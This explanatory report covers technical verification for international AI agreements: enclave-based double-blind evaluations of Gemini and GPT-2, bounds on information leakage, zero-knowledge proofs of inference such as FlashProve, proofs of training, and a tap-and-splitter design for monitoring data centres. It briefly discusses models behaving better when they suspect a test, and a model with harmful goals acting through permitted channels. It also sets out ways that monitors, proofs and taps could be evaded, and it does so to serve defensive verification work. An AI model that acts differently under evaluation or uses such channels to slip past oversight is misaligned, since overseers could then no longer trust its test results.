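The pilot showed that two organisations could complete the procedure, which was its purpose. It did not test whether the enclave could keep a secret from a determined attacker. The institute could see the model's whole architecture, which a company would normally want to hide. The organisations relied on Microsoft and Nvidia to check the attestations. The team also warned that in a large cluster, the timing of messages between chips could leak information about a model, which does not happen with a single chip.

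Harack wrote in April 2026 that companies and government institutes could already use the pilot's approach at scale. The pilot used GPT-2 and five questions, which is weak evidence for that claim. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot missed its main goal of having two organisations trust an enclave with things they actually wanted to protect.

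### Testing Gemini with real secrets

Google DeepMind went further in August 2026, when it let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its smaller commercial models, in an enclave. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, ran one test using questions from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety test by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions had never been given to any model and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another test with its own private questions.

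Only AVERI could decrypt the answers, and its staff graded them. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI then gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score for the model.

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, state on Google DeepMind's behalf that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The joint technical report by Trask and colleagues, several of whom also work at Google, lists three reasons for caution:

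- Removing all of Google's proprietary code from the software that ran the model would have taken too much work. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code, and the approved list did not cover all of it.
- Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because Google's private signing keys go into each build. The source code is public, and an outside party has validated the build process.
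- Google's own services signed and checked the attestation.

Enclaves are supposed to protect a customer unless the cloud company and the chip maker conspire. In this test, Google was the cloud company, owned the model, and helped vouch for the enclave. AVERI knew about the unreadable code and accepted the arrangement. That was reasonable because the main aim was to keep the test questions out of training data, and Google would gain little by cheating to get 2.5 Flash-Lite through an unpublished test. A government that suspected a rival of hiding a military model would have to give the same three gaps much more weight.

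The test ran on a single H100, but the largest models need many chips working together, so the team plans to extend the method to clusters next. Trask and colleagues expect the method to require little extra computation, citing an Nvidia estimate of less than 5%, and again found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computation. NIST is also working with OpenMined on private evaluations and intends to use what it learns in voluntary standards.

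### Public code and private keys

Public code helps protect secrets because it lets both sides see what can leave the enclave. If the last line of the program returns a single number, the company knows the government will get a number and not the weights. With closed code, the company would have to trust the government or whoever wrote the program.

Both sides still have to trust the chip maker when they check that the enclave is running that code, because the maker certifies each chip's signing key. Anyone who got hold of the maker's certification keys could certify ordinary software that imitates an enclave. That software could report all the right hashes while its owner read everything sent to it, and even a careful review of the public code would not reveal the fake.

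Trask and colleagues argue that the closed software at the bottom of the chip is less worrying than it sounds. Every customer gets the same version, so a cloud company cannot prepare a special one for a particular victim, and customers can refuse versions with known faults. This is a good reason to worry less about a dishonest cloud company, but it does not help a government that fears the chip maker itself, or another government with power over the chip maker.

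Physical access to the machines is the other weakness, and researchers who had it broke several of these protections in 2025. Intel (2025) and AMD (2025) responded that such attacks are outside the protections' scope, and AMD said it did not plan a fix. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia did not intend the version on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks either.

The makers' position makes sense for their usual customers, who rent machines in a guarded building from a company with a reputation to lose. But in an inspection, one of the two parties owns the building. A company hosting the enclave in its data centre could try to read the questions or fake the result, and a government hosting it in its laboratory could try to copy the weights.

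Harack and colleagues therefore propose a neutral data centre, perhaps in a third country, that both sides guard and monitor. The company would do its everyday work on its own machines, which would produce commitments to the data but would not need confidential computing. Later it would bring selected data to the neutral site for testing, and the commitments would show whether the data was genuine. Both sides could also monitor the site's chips from the factory onwards. This would make a physical attack much harder to carry out unnoticed, but it would not help if the agreement collapsed and the host country seized the building.

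### How much a verdict can leak

Once the company knows what the code can output, it can calculate the most the government could learn. Suppose each audit ends with a verdict of pass or fail, and the government runs 10,000 audits a day. Each verdict is one bit, so the verdicts can leak at most 10,000 bits a day, even if the government has hidden malicious code in the audit.

A 200-gigabyte model contains 1.6 trillion bits. At one bit per verdict and 10,000 verdicts a day, sending it out would take 160 million days, or about 438,000 years. A 256-bit key would need only 256 verdicts, or about 37 minutes. If the key unlocked an encrypted copy of the weights that the government had already stolen, the government would have the whole model.

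How much secret information could leak depends heavily on the form of the result. AVERI received Gemini's full answers, as any user of a chatbot does. If a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, a token can carry up to 16.6 bits. At 1,000 tokens per answer and 10,000 answers a day, the entire 200-gigabyte model could in theory leak in about 26 years. That may not worry a company that already sells millions of answers a day, but the owner of a secret military model would want a much lower limit on what could leak.

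Several rules for the output follow from these numbers:

- Give one verdict for a whole batch of questions. A thousand separate verdicts release up to 1,000 bits, and a single verdict on all of them releases one.
- Limit the total number of verdicts as well as the daily rate, since a slow leak can continue for years.
- Count everything that can vary. An error message is a third possible outcome. If the code can choose among 1,024 distinguishable moments to send its verdict, the timing adds another 10 bits, so the enclave should release results on a fixed schedule.
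- Keep keys where the audit code cannot read them, and replace them often. No practical limit on verdicts can protect a secret that short.

Counting bits also doesn't measure how valuable each bit is. Harack and colleagues imagine a verifier who slips in a question about whether the model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. A one-bit yes would tell the verifier something about the prover's military. The designers of nuclear information barriers had the same problem.

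One remedy is to release only a total, with a little random noise added. Britain's Government Digital Service did this in a pilot for sharing data between countries, described in its *using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (2025). Researchers could request only certain kinds of result, such as counts and averages. An enclave added up the figures from the two sites so that neither saw the other's raw numbers. The system then added the noise and hid any result below five.

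The noise met a standard called differential privacy, with ε = 1. At this setting, changing one person's record can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. For a simple count, the noise usually shifts the result by only one or two.

In a test of 1,000 questions, this noise would barely affect the total score, but it would make the answer to a single question about camouflage very hard to work out. Repeating the test weakens the protection because the noise averages out. Ten runs at ε = 1 can reveal as much as one run at ε = 10, so the two sides would have to agree on a total ε for the whole inspection. The noise would also give no protection if all 1,000 questions were about camouflage.

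Sometimes no automatic test can settle a question, and a person has to look at the data. Harack and colleagues would let this assessor send out one bit per judgment, possibly with something as simple as a flag that both sides can see from far outside the building. The assessor's memory can't be erased afterwards, so Harack and colleagues mention bans on working for a government or a major AI company for some years and, in extreme cases, years of living in isolation, which they consider unworkable in most situations.

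### Rules that help a cheater

Public checking code can help a cheater in the same way as a public alarm threshold. If the government publishes a program that searches training code for known ways to lock a model's abilities behind a password, the company can run the program privately and keep changing its code until the search finds nothing. It couldn't test its code this way if the program were secret.

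The company still needs to know what it is forbidden to do. The government can publish the rule, "no hidden abilities", without publishing every method it uses to detect them. Both sides should commit to their secrets before the test begins, so that neither can adjust its secret after learning something about the other's.

| Secret | Who commits to it, and when | When the other side can see it |
|---|---|---|
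| Model weights | The company, before the government reveals anything about the test | Never; the hash shows that the tested model is the one in use |
| Activity log | The company, every hour | When the government picks records to check |
| Test questions | The government, before the company submits its model | A random sample after the test, and the rest when the government stops using them, unless they are dangerous |
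| Alarm thresholds | The government, before monitoring starts | After the government has replaced them |
| Training methods | The company, before training | After several years, if the agreement requires it |

The last row comes from a proposal by Harack and colleagues to make companies publish old algorithms once open models have caught up. The hash would prove that a company had published the algorithm it actually used. For the largest models, Harack and colleagues suggest an agreement could require publication sooner.

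The company can use the commitment to check whether the test was fair. If the government commits to each question separately, the company can pick some at random after the test and ask to see them. If 5% of the questions are unfair and the company sees 60, its chance of missing all the unfair ones is 0.95^60, or about 5%. The government then has to replace the 60 questions it revealed. Sampling works poorly against spying, because a sample of 60 would miss a single question about camouflage among 1,000 about 94% of the time. Protection against spying therefore has to come from the limits on output.

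Harack and colleagues call the general difficulty the "Who watches the watchers?" problem. If the government's questions are secret, somebody has to check them, and then somebody has to check the checker. They offer some partial remedies but don't claim to have solved it. Assessors from neutral countries could examine the questions. The enclave could swap some of the secret questions for public ones on the declared subject, and a large change in the results would suggest that the secret questions were about something else. The company could also write its own checks and reveal them only after the government had committed to its questions. The government would then have to accept or refuse the check, and refusing a harmless one would look bad. Each check works only once, because the government can prepare for it the next time.

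Keeping the questions secret also cannot stop a model from noticing that it is being tested. The Information reports that newer models notice this more often, and that Anthropic found its Mythos model mentioned being tested more than earlier models had. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test could pass even if nobody at the company had seen the questions. The government could make its questions harder to distinguish from ordinary use, for example by mixing them with real requests from the company's log. The enclave would let the government use those requests without reading them.

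Secrecy makes it harder for others to rely on the result. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), argues that evaluators need to disclose enough for others to interpret a result correctly and judge its quality and limits. An evaluator can do much of this without giving away the test, by publishing the subjects, the number of questions, the grading method and a few retired examples. A third government deciding whether to trust the company's model would need at least these details as well as the score.

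## Using cryptographic proofs so that the builder need not be trusted

An enclave protects both sides' secrets only if its chip works as claimed, and inspectors have no practical way to confirm that for a chip with 80 billion transistors. A zero-knowledge proof would let the government check that an answer came from the approved model, even if the company ran the model on hardware and software that nobody else had examined.

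In the data centre example, a proof of inference would work like this:

1. The company publishes a commitment to the approved model's weights.
2. The model receives a request and answers it as usual.
3. The company's proving program works through the same calculation and produces a file, the proof.
4. The government's checking program takes the commitment, the request, the answer and the proof, and accepts or rejects the answer. It needs neither the weights nor an AI chip.

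### Why a false proof fails

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check the product of two tables without multiplying them again. Suppose the company claims that A × B = C, where each table has n rows and n columns. Multiplying A by B in the usual way takes n³ multiplications. The government can instead pick a column of n random numbers, r, and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes 3n² multiplications. If n is 5,000, that is 75 million multiplications instead of 125 billion.

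If the arithmetic is done modulo a prime p and C contains any error, the two results match with probability at most 1/p. For a prime near 2 billion, that is at most about one chance in 2 billion, and repeating the check with new random numbers lowers it further.

If the company knew r before fixing C, it could choose a false C that passes. In a live exchange, the government would therefore wait for a commitment to C before sending r. To avoid the exchange, both programs can calculate r by hashing everything the company has committed to so far. Any change to C then changes r, and the proof becomes one file that anyone can check later.

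A real proof system is much more complicated, since the government cannot see the weights and a model does more than multiply. But it also relies on random checks of data that the company has already fixed. Cryptographers ask for three properties, the first of which opens the MIT lecture slides of Paradise (2026), in *Self-Proving Models*:

- Completeness means that if the answer did come from the committed weights and the company follows the procedure, the checking program accepts the proof.
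- Soundness means that if the answer did not come from those weights, the checking program almost certainly rejects the proof, whatever program the company used to make it.
- Zero knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing about the weights except that the claim is true. The formal test is whether a program that has never seen the weights could produce convincing imitations if it were free to choose the random challenges itself, which a real prover cannot do.

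Because soundness holds against any proving program, the government does not have to care who wrote that program. It can be secret, badly written or designed to cheat, and the worst it can do is fail to produce an acceptable proof. The government does have to trust the checking program, since a rigged one could accept everything.

For secrecy, the roles are reversed, because zero knowledge holds only if the proving program follows the procedure. Proofs contain random numbers, and a rigged proving program could hide pieces of the model's weights in these numbers. If a proof is 19 megabytes long and 1% of it can carry hidden data, about a million proofs could leak a 200-gigabyte model. The company should therefore write or inspect the proving program, and the government should do the same for the checking program, so that each side depends only on software that it runs itself.

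### What FlashProve can prove

On November 2, 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced a prototype called FlashProve. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with researchers from the Swiss university EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, an Israeli company that makes proof systems for blockchains.

The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters that anyone can download. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it sends each token to a few specialised sub-networks, called experts, and uses only about 17 billion parameters at a time. FlashProve saves work by proving only the calculations that took place. It also checks that each token went to the right experts, without revealing which ones.

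Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, and 孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, a Chinese account of the technical report, give these figures:

| Step | Equipment | Time | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to the weights, once for about 16 million requests | The company's server | 39 minutes | The user downloads about 6.5 MB |
| Prove one request | One H100 and 24 processor cores | 58 seconds | 19 MB |
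| Prove 24 requests together | The same | 223 seconds, or about 9 seconds each | 19 MB each |
| Check one proof | 24 processor threads, no AI chip | 17 seconds | None |

FlashProve's headline speed of about 110 tokens a second comes from the batch of 24 requests. The figure counts all 1,024 tokens in each request's window, but in that test each proof checked only one output token, the first after the prompt. It confirmed that the committed model gave this token the highest score.

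A user would usually want to check the whole reply. According to 孙, the team also tried proofs that covered every token in the reply, and these took no measurably longer to make. The speed was about 39 reply tokens a second, or roughly 360 per request. So one proof can cover a short answer, but the limit of 1,024 tokens for prompt and reply together rules out long documents and most programming work.

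Commercial chatbots do not always choose the highest-scoring token, so a proof of their output would also have to cover the random choice of token, perhaps with a shared seed like the one in DiFR.

The team ran a version of Maverick that uses only whole numbers, because these proof systems need exact arithmetic and AI chips normally round their results as they go. A company that served customers the ordinary version could answer honestly and still be unable to prove it, so it would have to serve the whole-number version as well.

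Making the proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as processing the same requests with vLLM, a standard program for running language models, and about 94 times as much when vLLM ran at the heaviest load tested. The comparison covers only the stage in which a model reads tokens in parallel. Writing an answer one token at a time uses more GPU time per token, so the ratio for a complete answer would probably be lower.

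These requirements are high but have fallen quickly. An earlier open-source system, VerInf, also produced a proof for Maverick. It took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on a desktop machine, and the proof was 93.6 gigabytes and took 17.7 hours to check. The hardware and the task were different, so the two results do not give an exact speed-up, but few inspectors could have used a proof of that size.

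### Checking one request in a thousand

A company doesn't have to prove every answer. With FlashProve, users get their answers immediately, and separate machines make the proofs later from a complete record. The government can therefore wait until the answers are fixed, pick some at random and ask for proofs of those. If it picks one in a thousand, the proofs add 7.2 to 9.4% to the original GPU time.

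A service that answers 10 million short requests a day would have to give the government 10,000 proofs, which two H100s could generate. If the company had secretly used a different model for one answer in a thousand, the chance that none of the 10,000 proofs would reveal it is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

Sampling is much less likely to catch a rare substitution. If the company switched models for a single request, perhaps one from a foreign ministry, the chance of catching it would be one in a thousand. The ministry could protect itself by asking for a proof of every answer it relied on. But the proof would arrive after the answer, and it could not undo a decision already made or recover information already leaked.

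Recomputation takes far less computing than a cryptographic proof, about as much as the original request, but the company has to let a trusted machine hold the weights. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) propose a method between the two in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. The company commits to a record of the model's intermediate results, then reveals entries along randomly chosen paths through the network. On models including Llama-2-7B, this cut the time to make a proof from minutes to milliseconds. The drawbacks are that the government gets a weaker guarantee and the company has to show it the revealed entries.

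### Two checking programs, and what the formal proof covers

FlashProve has two programs for checking proofs, because a mistake in one could let a false proof through. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, describes a fast one in C++ for everyday use and a slow one in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step. The Lean program serves as a reference for the C++ program, and the two agreed on every test proof.

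The team used Lean to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. The team also proved that the Lean checking program accepts only claims that the soundness theorem covers. The C++ program has no such proof. Even if it agreed with the Lean program in tests, an attacker might still be able to design an input that fools only one of them. A government could use the C++ program for routine checks and run the Lean one whenever a result mattered.

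FlashProve exists as a protocol in the paper, a protocol in Lean and running code, and the team does not promise that the three match. Somebody has to read the Lean statements and judge whether they are equivalent to the paper's, and the repository includes an interactive display to help. The proving program has no formal proof. That does not weaken soundness, but a company worried about leaking its weights would have to rely on ordinary code review.

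A formal proof can be correct and still prove the wrong thing. Suppose the Lean version of the protocol accidentally let the company choose any expert for each token, not just the one the model would have chosen. Lean would still accept a valid proof about that faulty protocol. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that now that AI has made proofs easier to write, the hard part is deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. Their company sells verification services, but the problem they describe is real.

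It also appears in pure mathematics. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with its Lean version and found that the arguments do not correspond. The Lean proof stands on its own, but it gives a reader no reason to trust the written one. A government reviewing FlashProve should therefore rely on the Lean statements and the code, and treat the paper as an explanation.

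Experts still have to review the cryptography. Rahul Dalal, who worked on FlashProve, had earlier used Anthropic's Claude to formalise the main theorems of VEIL, a program that adds zero knowledge to other proof systems. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal writes that the result is strong evidence that VEIL's theorems follow from their assumptions, but no substitute for thorough peer review. FlashProve assumes, among other things, that its hash function is secure, and a newly discovered weakness could overturn that assumption. The team chose a design based on hashes partly because it should resist quantum computers.

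The gap between the formal proof and the running code may become easier to close. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A proof about compiled code does not depend on the compiler, so it also deals with the kind of attack Thompson described. Proving that the C++ program accepts exactly what the Lean one accepts would probably be harder than proving those properties, but it is the same kind of task.

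### What a rival could use without trusting Anthropic

One laboratory led the development of FlashProve, but much of the expertise came from outside. Of the eight people named on the announcement, two list only Anthropic as their employer and two more were on its fellowship programmes. The other four came from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The project differed from the joint development that the Los Alamos group proposed for nuclear equipment, because no rival government took part.

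Anthropic published the technical report, the protocol specification, the proving program, both checking programs and the Lean proofs. The code has an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and change it. But Anthropic has marked the repository as unmaintained, so nobody has promised to fix flaws or extend the program to new models.

A suspicious government could still use a good deal of it:

- It could write its own checking program from the specification and run it on its own computers.
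- It could check the Lean proofs with its own copy of Lean, after its mathematicians had read the statements.
- It could try to make false proofs and see whether either checking program accepts them.
- It could let the company use any proving program, including a secret one.

The government would not need Anthropic's servers, keys or signatures for any of this, whereas Nvidia's location checks depend on Nvidia's own servers.

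The lack of maintenance matters less for a checking program than for most software, because the program can stay the same as long as the protocol does. But the government would need its own staff to respond if someone found a flaw, and the two sides would have to agree on any change to the protocol.

A system can also be too closed for outsiders to trust its proofs. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* examines Attestable, which launched commercially in August 2026 with a claimed speed of 53 tokens a second. The company released nothing that outsiders could test and did not name its proof system, so they could not judge whether its proofs were sound. The proving program could have stayed secret, but a government needs to know the rules that its checking program applies.

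Other groups are developing the same technology, which further reduces dependence on Anthropic. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Lagrange Labs and several universities that proves all the tokens a model generates. *Proof-based general-purpose computing with Magnetar* (Setty, 2026), from Microsoft, presents a general-purpose proof system that works with standard programming languages and aims to resist quantum computers.

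AI companies have their own reasons to pay for such work. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that proofs of inference can help a developer detect insiders who tamper with its models. Before releasing FlashProve, Anthropic had publicly committed to building a prototype.

### What a proof of inference leaves open

A proof identifies the weights that produced an answer, but those weights may belong to a dangerous model. To connect the proof to a safety test, the evaluator has to record the same commitment to the weights when it tests the model. In the enclave procedure, the company could supply the commitment with the weights, and the enclave could check that they match.

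The government also has to know the exact input. Chatbot companies usually add their own instructions before the user's message, and these can greatly change the model's behaviour. If a company keeps its instructions secret, it could commit to them and prove that it used the same ones for the test and for the public service.

FlashProve does not hide the model's architecture, meaning the number and arrangement of its layers. This was not a problem for Maverick, which is public, but leading companies often treat their architectures as trade secrets.

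Anthropic suggests that regulators could also ask for proofs that hardware is serving users and not training new models. 孙 points out that such proofs show that the declared inference took place but cannot rule out training at the same time. They also do not show which machine did the work, since the company could run the model in one building and make the proofs in another.

### Proofs of training

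If a company could prove how it trained a model, a government could check whether the training stayed below an agreed limit on computing power or used only permitted data. Proving how a model was trained is much harder than proving a single answer. One earlier system needs about 250 seconds to prove one step of fine-tuning, a light form of further training, on a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, a million steps would take almost eight years, and the largest training runs use models many times larger.

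In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed proving only a random sample of the work:

1. Before training, the company commits to the model's architecture, its starting weights and its training data.
2. At every step, the AI chips hash some of the intermediate results in each layer, and the company publishes a summary hash.
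3. A network tap that belongs to the auditor hashes the traffic between machines.
4. The auditor picks a step at random. The company loads the weights it saved for that step and runs the step again.
5. The company proves that the results match both sets of hashes, and that a random selection of the calculations is correct.

The proof would cover the rounded arithmetic that AI chips perform, so the company would not need a whole-number version of the model. It would also keep the architecture secret, which FlashProve does not do.

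Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Most of the added cost comes from making the chips give exactly the same result each time, because otherwise an honest company could not reproduce its own hashes. Saving the weights for 100 steps would take 81 terabytes, which is modest for a large data centre. The estimate does not include the cost of making the proofs, and nobody has yet run the whole scheme.

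They expect a usable prototype to take about 36 months and list 13 problems that researchers must solve first. The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models like Maverick, training spread over several data centres, or reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Companies rely heavily on all three, so even a successful prototype would have to be extended before it could check many of today's most advanced models.

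Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues prefer this route to special verification chips, partly because a handful of vendors control the chips' designs and developing them would take six to ten years. However, their scheme still depends on some hardware. Without the tap, a company could invent a consistent set of hashes for training that never happened, while its machines did something else. Against well-resourced opponents, they want the auditor to own the tap. A network card with attestation would be easier to install, but the auditor would again have to trust its manufacturer. Neither device would detect traffic between chips inside the same machine.

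## Letting each side use its own equipment

With zero-knowledge proofs, the government doesn't have to trust the company's machines, but the proposed method of checking training still needs a network tap that both sides accept. The two sides could design the tap jointly, as the Los Alamos group suggested for nuclear equipment. In the 2026 working paper, Cankaya proposes another approach, in which neither side has to trust a chip that the other supplied. The government builds its own tap, the company builds its own equipment to watch the tap, and the parts between them are simple enough for both to inspect.

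The paper is a draft that invites corrections. Nobody has built the whole system, though most of its parts are ordinary network equipment. Cankaya wants the system to fit existing data centres, take weeks or months to deploy, and cost less than 10% as much as the AI hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%.

### From a request to a verdict

The design separates recording the work from judging it. If a customer sends the company's model a question, this is what happens:

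1. The question enters the data centre along a fibre-optic cable, and the answer leaves the same way. The government's tap copies both, along with everything else on the cable.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in batches, signs the hashes and sends them to the government. It does not work out where one answer ends and the next begins, because that would take more complicated hardware.
3. The company stores the traffic and writes a list that links each piece of work to its hashes.
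4. Later, the government picks some hashes at random. The company has to bring the matching traffic into a sealed room in its own data centre, together with the model's weights and the settings it used.
5. Inside the room, each side's machines check the traffic against the hashes, run the request through the model again and compare the results. They also check that the work was allowed, for example that the model is on the approved list.
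6. If the machines agree, a short verdict leaves the room and goes to both sides.

The government never receives the traffic itself, and the hashes keep the company from rewriting its records afterwards.

### How the company watches the government's tap

The tap handles customers' messages in readable form, so the company needs to know that nothing except hashes reaches the government. It can check this with an optical splitter. The simplest kind is two glass fibres melted together side by side, so that some of the light in one crosses into the other. Both fibres carry the same signal, only dimmer. A splitter has no processor or software, and an inspector can check it under a microscope.

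The company puts a splitter on the fibre that carries the tap's output. The company then calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic and compares them with what the tap sent. If the tap had added a customer's message, its output would differ from the company's hashes.

A rigged tap could still hide a message in the light itself by slightly changing its timing or wavelength. The company therefore adds a relay, which removes any hidden pattern by converting the light into an electrical signal and sending the same hashes on with the company's own laser. The government needs to know that the relay hasn't altered the hashes, so another splitter returns some of the relay's light to the tap, which checks that nothing has changed. The tap also leaves out timestamps, because their last digits could carry a message. Each side records when the hashes arrive instead.

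One popular retelling calls the design the "Glass Perimeter", since only light in glass passes between the two sides' equipment.

The company could also hide messages in the traffic that leaves its data centre. Network packets contain some numbers that must be unpredictable for security, and whoever chooses those numbers can use them to encode a message. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which Cankaya wrote with four others, describes a filter that overwrites them with random numbers that neither side controls. Each side commits to a string of random bits, and then both reveal their strings. The filter combines them, writing 0 where the two bits are the same and 1 where they differ, so 0110 and 1010 give 1100. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its bits at random. Both sides can use splitters to check that the filter used the right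 numbers.

### Running the work again in a sealed room

Cankaya recommends at least three sets of machines for the room: one the company trusts, one the government trusts, and one from a third party. They should come from different suppliers and share as little code as possible, so that one flaw does not affect all of them. Splitters deliver the same data to each set, and no verdict leaves the room until the results match. The room might need only three racks of servers.

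If a government doesn't have its own AI chips that are fast enough to run the company's model, it can use an ordinary commercial chip controlled by a small computer that it does trust. The small computer gives the chip the weights and the request but withholds the answer the company claims to have produced, so a rigged chip cannot simply repeat that answer. The settings also have to follow a fixed format, because otherwise the company could hide the answer in them.

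The small computer can be very simple. Cankaya cites TrustGuard, an academic prototype that checks an untrusted processor's work before letting any results out. Its checking circuit took only 3,543 lines of hardware code.

This depends on getting exactly the same answer twice. If the check tolerates small rounding differences, the company can choose between words that the model rates almost equally, and a series of such choices can encode a message. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that about 0.1 bits per token could leak this way. In the worst case, 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each would leak 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

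Cankaya thinks exact repetition is possible if the company records the type of chip, the weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together. Only the number of requests processed together changes from moment to moment.

In the forum discussion of Cankaya's draft, one reader said this demands more than it seems to, because every library, compiler and custom routine has to behave identically and any update could break the match. The reader added that if this made monitored machines slow and expensive, companies would move their work to unmonitored ones. Cankaya replied that the common programs for running language models already give identical results under fixed conditions, and that the code for DeepSeek's V4 model does so even when the number of requests changes. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training, where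 each step depends on the state left by the previous one. Cankaya would start with inference and rely on tests of finished models until methods for checking training are ready.

The room also has to keep the company's secrets from the government, whose own machines are handling them. Cankaya thinks almost no error is acceptable here, since leaking even a few bits could matter. A dishonest government machine could deliberately give a wrong result, which would block the verdict. Cankaya counts this as a leak of one bit and wants the two sides to agree on how many such faults to tolerate. The leak is larger if the government can tell which of 10,000 daily checks failed. The choice of which check to fail then carries about 13 bits, so at one fault a day, a 256-bit key could leak in 20 days.

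### What a clean set of checks proves

As with the company's activity log, n random checks all miss a forbidden share p of the recorded traffic with a chance of (1 − p)^n. To find the largest share that could plausibly go unnoticed, set this chance to 5% and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p is about 3/n. After n checks without a failure, the government can be 95% confident that less than about 3/n of the recorded traffic breaks the rules. With 300 checks the limit is about 1%, and with 10,000 it is about 0.03%.

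As with taking chips apart, the number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the data centre, but in a large one, even a small share of requests can be a large number. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 chips answer 17 billion requests a day, so with a limit of 0.03%, cheating on about 5 million requests a day could go undetected. After 30 days with 10,000 clean checks a day, the limit falls to 0.001%, or about 170,000 requests a day, assuming that any cheating was spread evenly over the month.

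The rule also assumes that every check of a violating record detects the violation. If the checks detect only half of the violations, the limit doubles to 6/n. The company must not be able to predict which records the government will pick. It must also not be able to discard records that would reveal a violation, so Cankaya would treat missing data as a failed check.

If records can be any size, the company could fit an enormous forbidden job into a few of them, and random checks would probably miss it. The two sides could prevent this by limiting how much computing one record can represent or by making larger jobs more likely to be checked.

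### Traffic that the taps never record

The 3/n rule covers only recorded traffic. If the company has a cable that bypasses the taps, the government could check a million records and learn nothing about what went through it. Guards and inspectors have to make sure every cable in or out passes through a tap. They also have to look for less obvious routes, such as radio signals, sound and small variations on the power lines. Cankaya would block these with filters, shielding and jamming, but considers it much more realistic to keep them below about a kilobit a second than to eliminate them.

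That limit slows the smuggling of a model much more than the smuggling of its answers. At 1,000 bits a second, sending out a 200-gigabyte model that the company had trained in secret would take about 51 years, while a written answer of 1,000 characters would take eight seconds. So the company could still use a forbidden model inside the data centre and send out the results.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* accepts that its device cannot prevent this and calls for separate checks on how much computing the chips have done. It also sets no limit on hidden messages coming into the data centre.

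Cankaya also suggests a check called a memory challenge. The government fills a machine's memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it and measures how quickly they come back. If the company had kept a secret model there, some of the random data would have to be stored elsewhere and would take longer to fetch. Wiping a group of servers this way would take tens of minutes for their working memory and hours for their disks. Amodo has begun experimenting with the technique.

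Another forum reader asked whether the design would prevent companies from training one model across several data centres, since the government could not rule out that data sent between them was also going to unmonitored chips. Cankaya called this a tricky case, because the links would be hard to secure and would carry so much data that recording all of it would be expensive. The government could instead record random samples, with the company unable to predict which link would be sampled or when. Cankaya also expects future data centres to be so large that companies will not need to train across several. Harack and colleagues plan on the assumption that companies will be able to spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency. If they are right, the links will become a central problem for the design.

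A government could also let its companies build data centres that the other side does not know about. A forum reader pointed out that the two sides would at least need a chip-tracking method that both trusted. Cankaya agreed that this was very important but left it out of the design, seeing it as more a political problem than a technical one.

### Cheaters who cannot afford to be caught

No part of the system is perfect, and Cankaya doesn't think it has to be. The design assumes a covert adversary, an idea from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. A covert adversary will cheat only if it expects to get away with it. Cheating does not pay if

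chance of being caught × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

If a government would lose ten times as much by being caught as it could gain by cheating, any chance of detection above 10% should deter it.

The need for secrecy helps the defender, because a covert attacker has to stop once exposed, while an open attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 5% chance of exposure, the chance of getting through 60 attempts unnoticed is 0.95^60, or about 5%. However, that calculation assumes the attempts are independent. Cankaya points out that an attacker can practise in secret on a copy of the system, and a method that has worked once will probably work again. Several unrelated layers make this harder, because the attacker has to defeat all of them each time.

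For the deterrent to work, a party caught cheating has to face a serious penalty soon afterward. If a secret training run takes three months and the dispute about it takes a year, the cheater will have its model long before it faces any penalty. A government that already plans to leave the agreement also has little to fear from being caught.

The threat of sanctions might not deter an AI model either, if the model did not care what happened after its discovery. One forum reader noted that the draft considers only human attackers. A model with harmful goals of its own could act through permitted channels, and its traffic would match the hashes and pass recomputation because the approved model produced it. Dealing with that danger would require tests of the model itself.

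### Deciding whether a failed check means cheating

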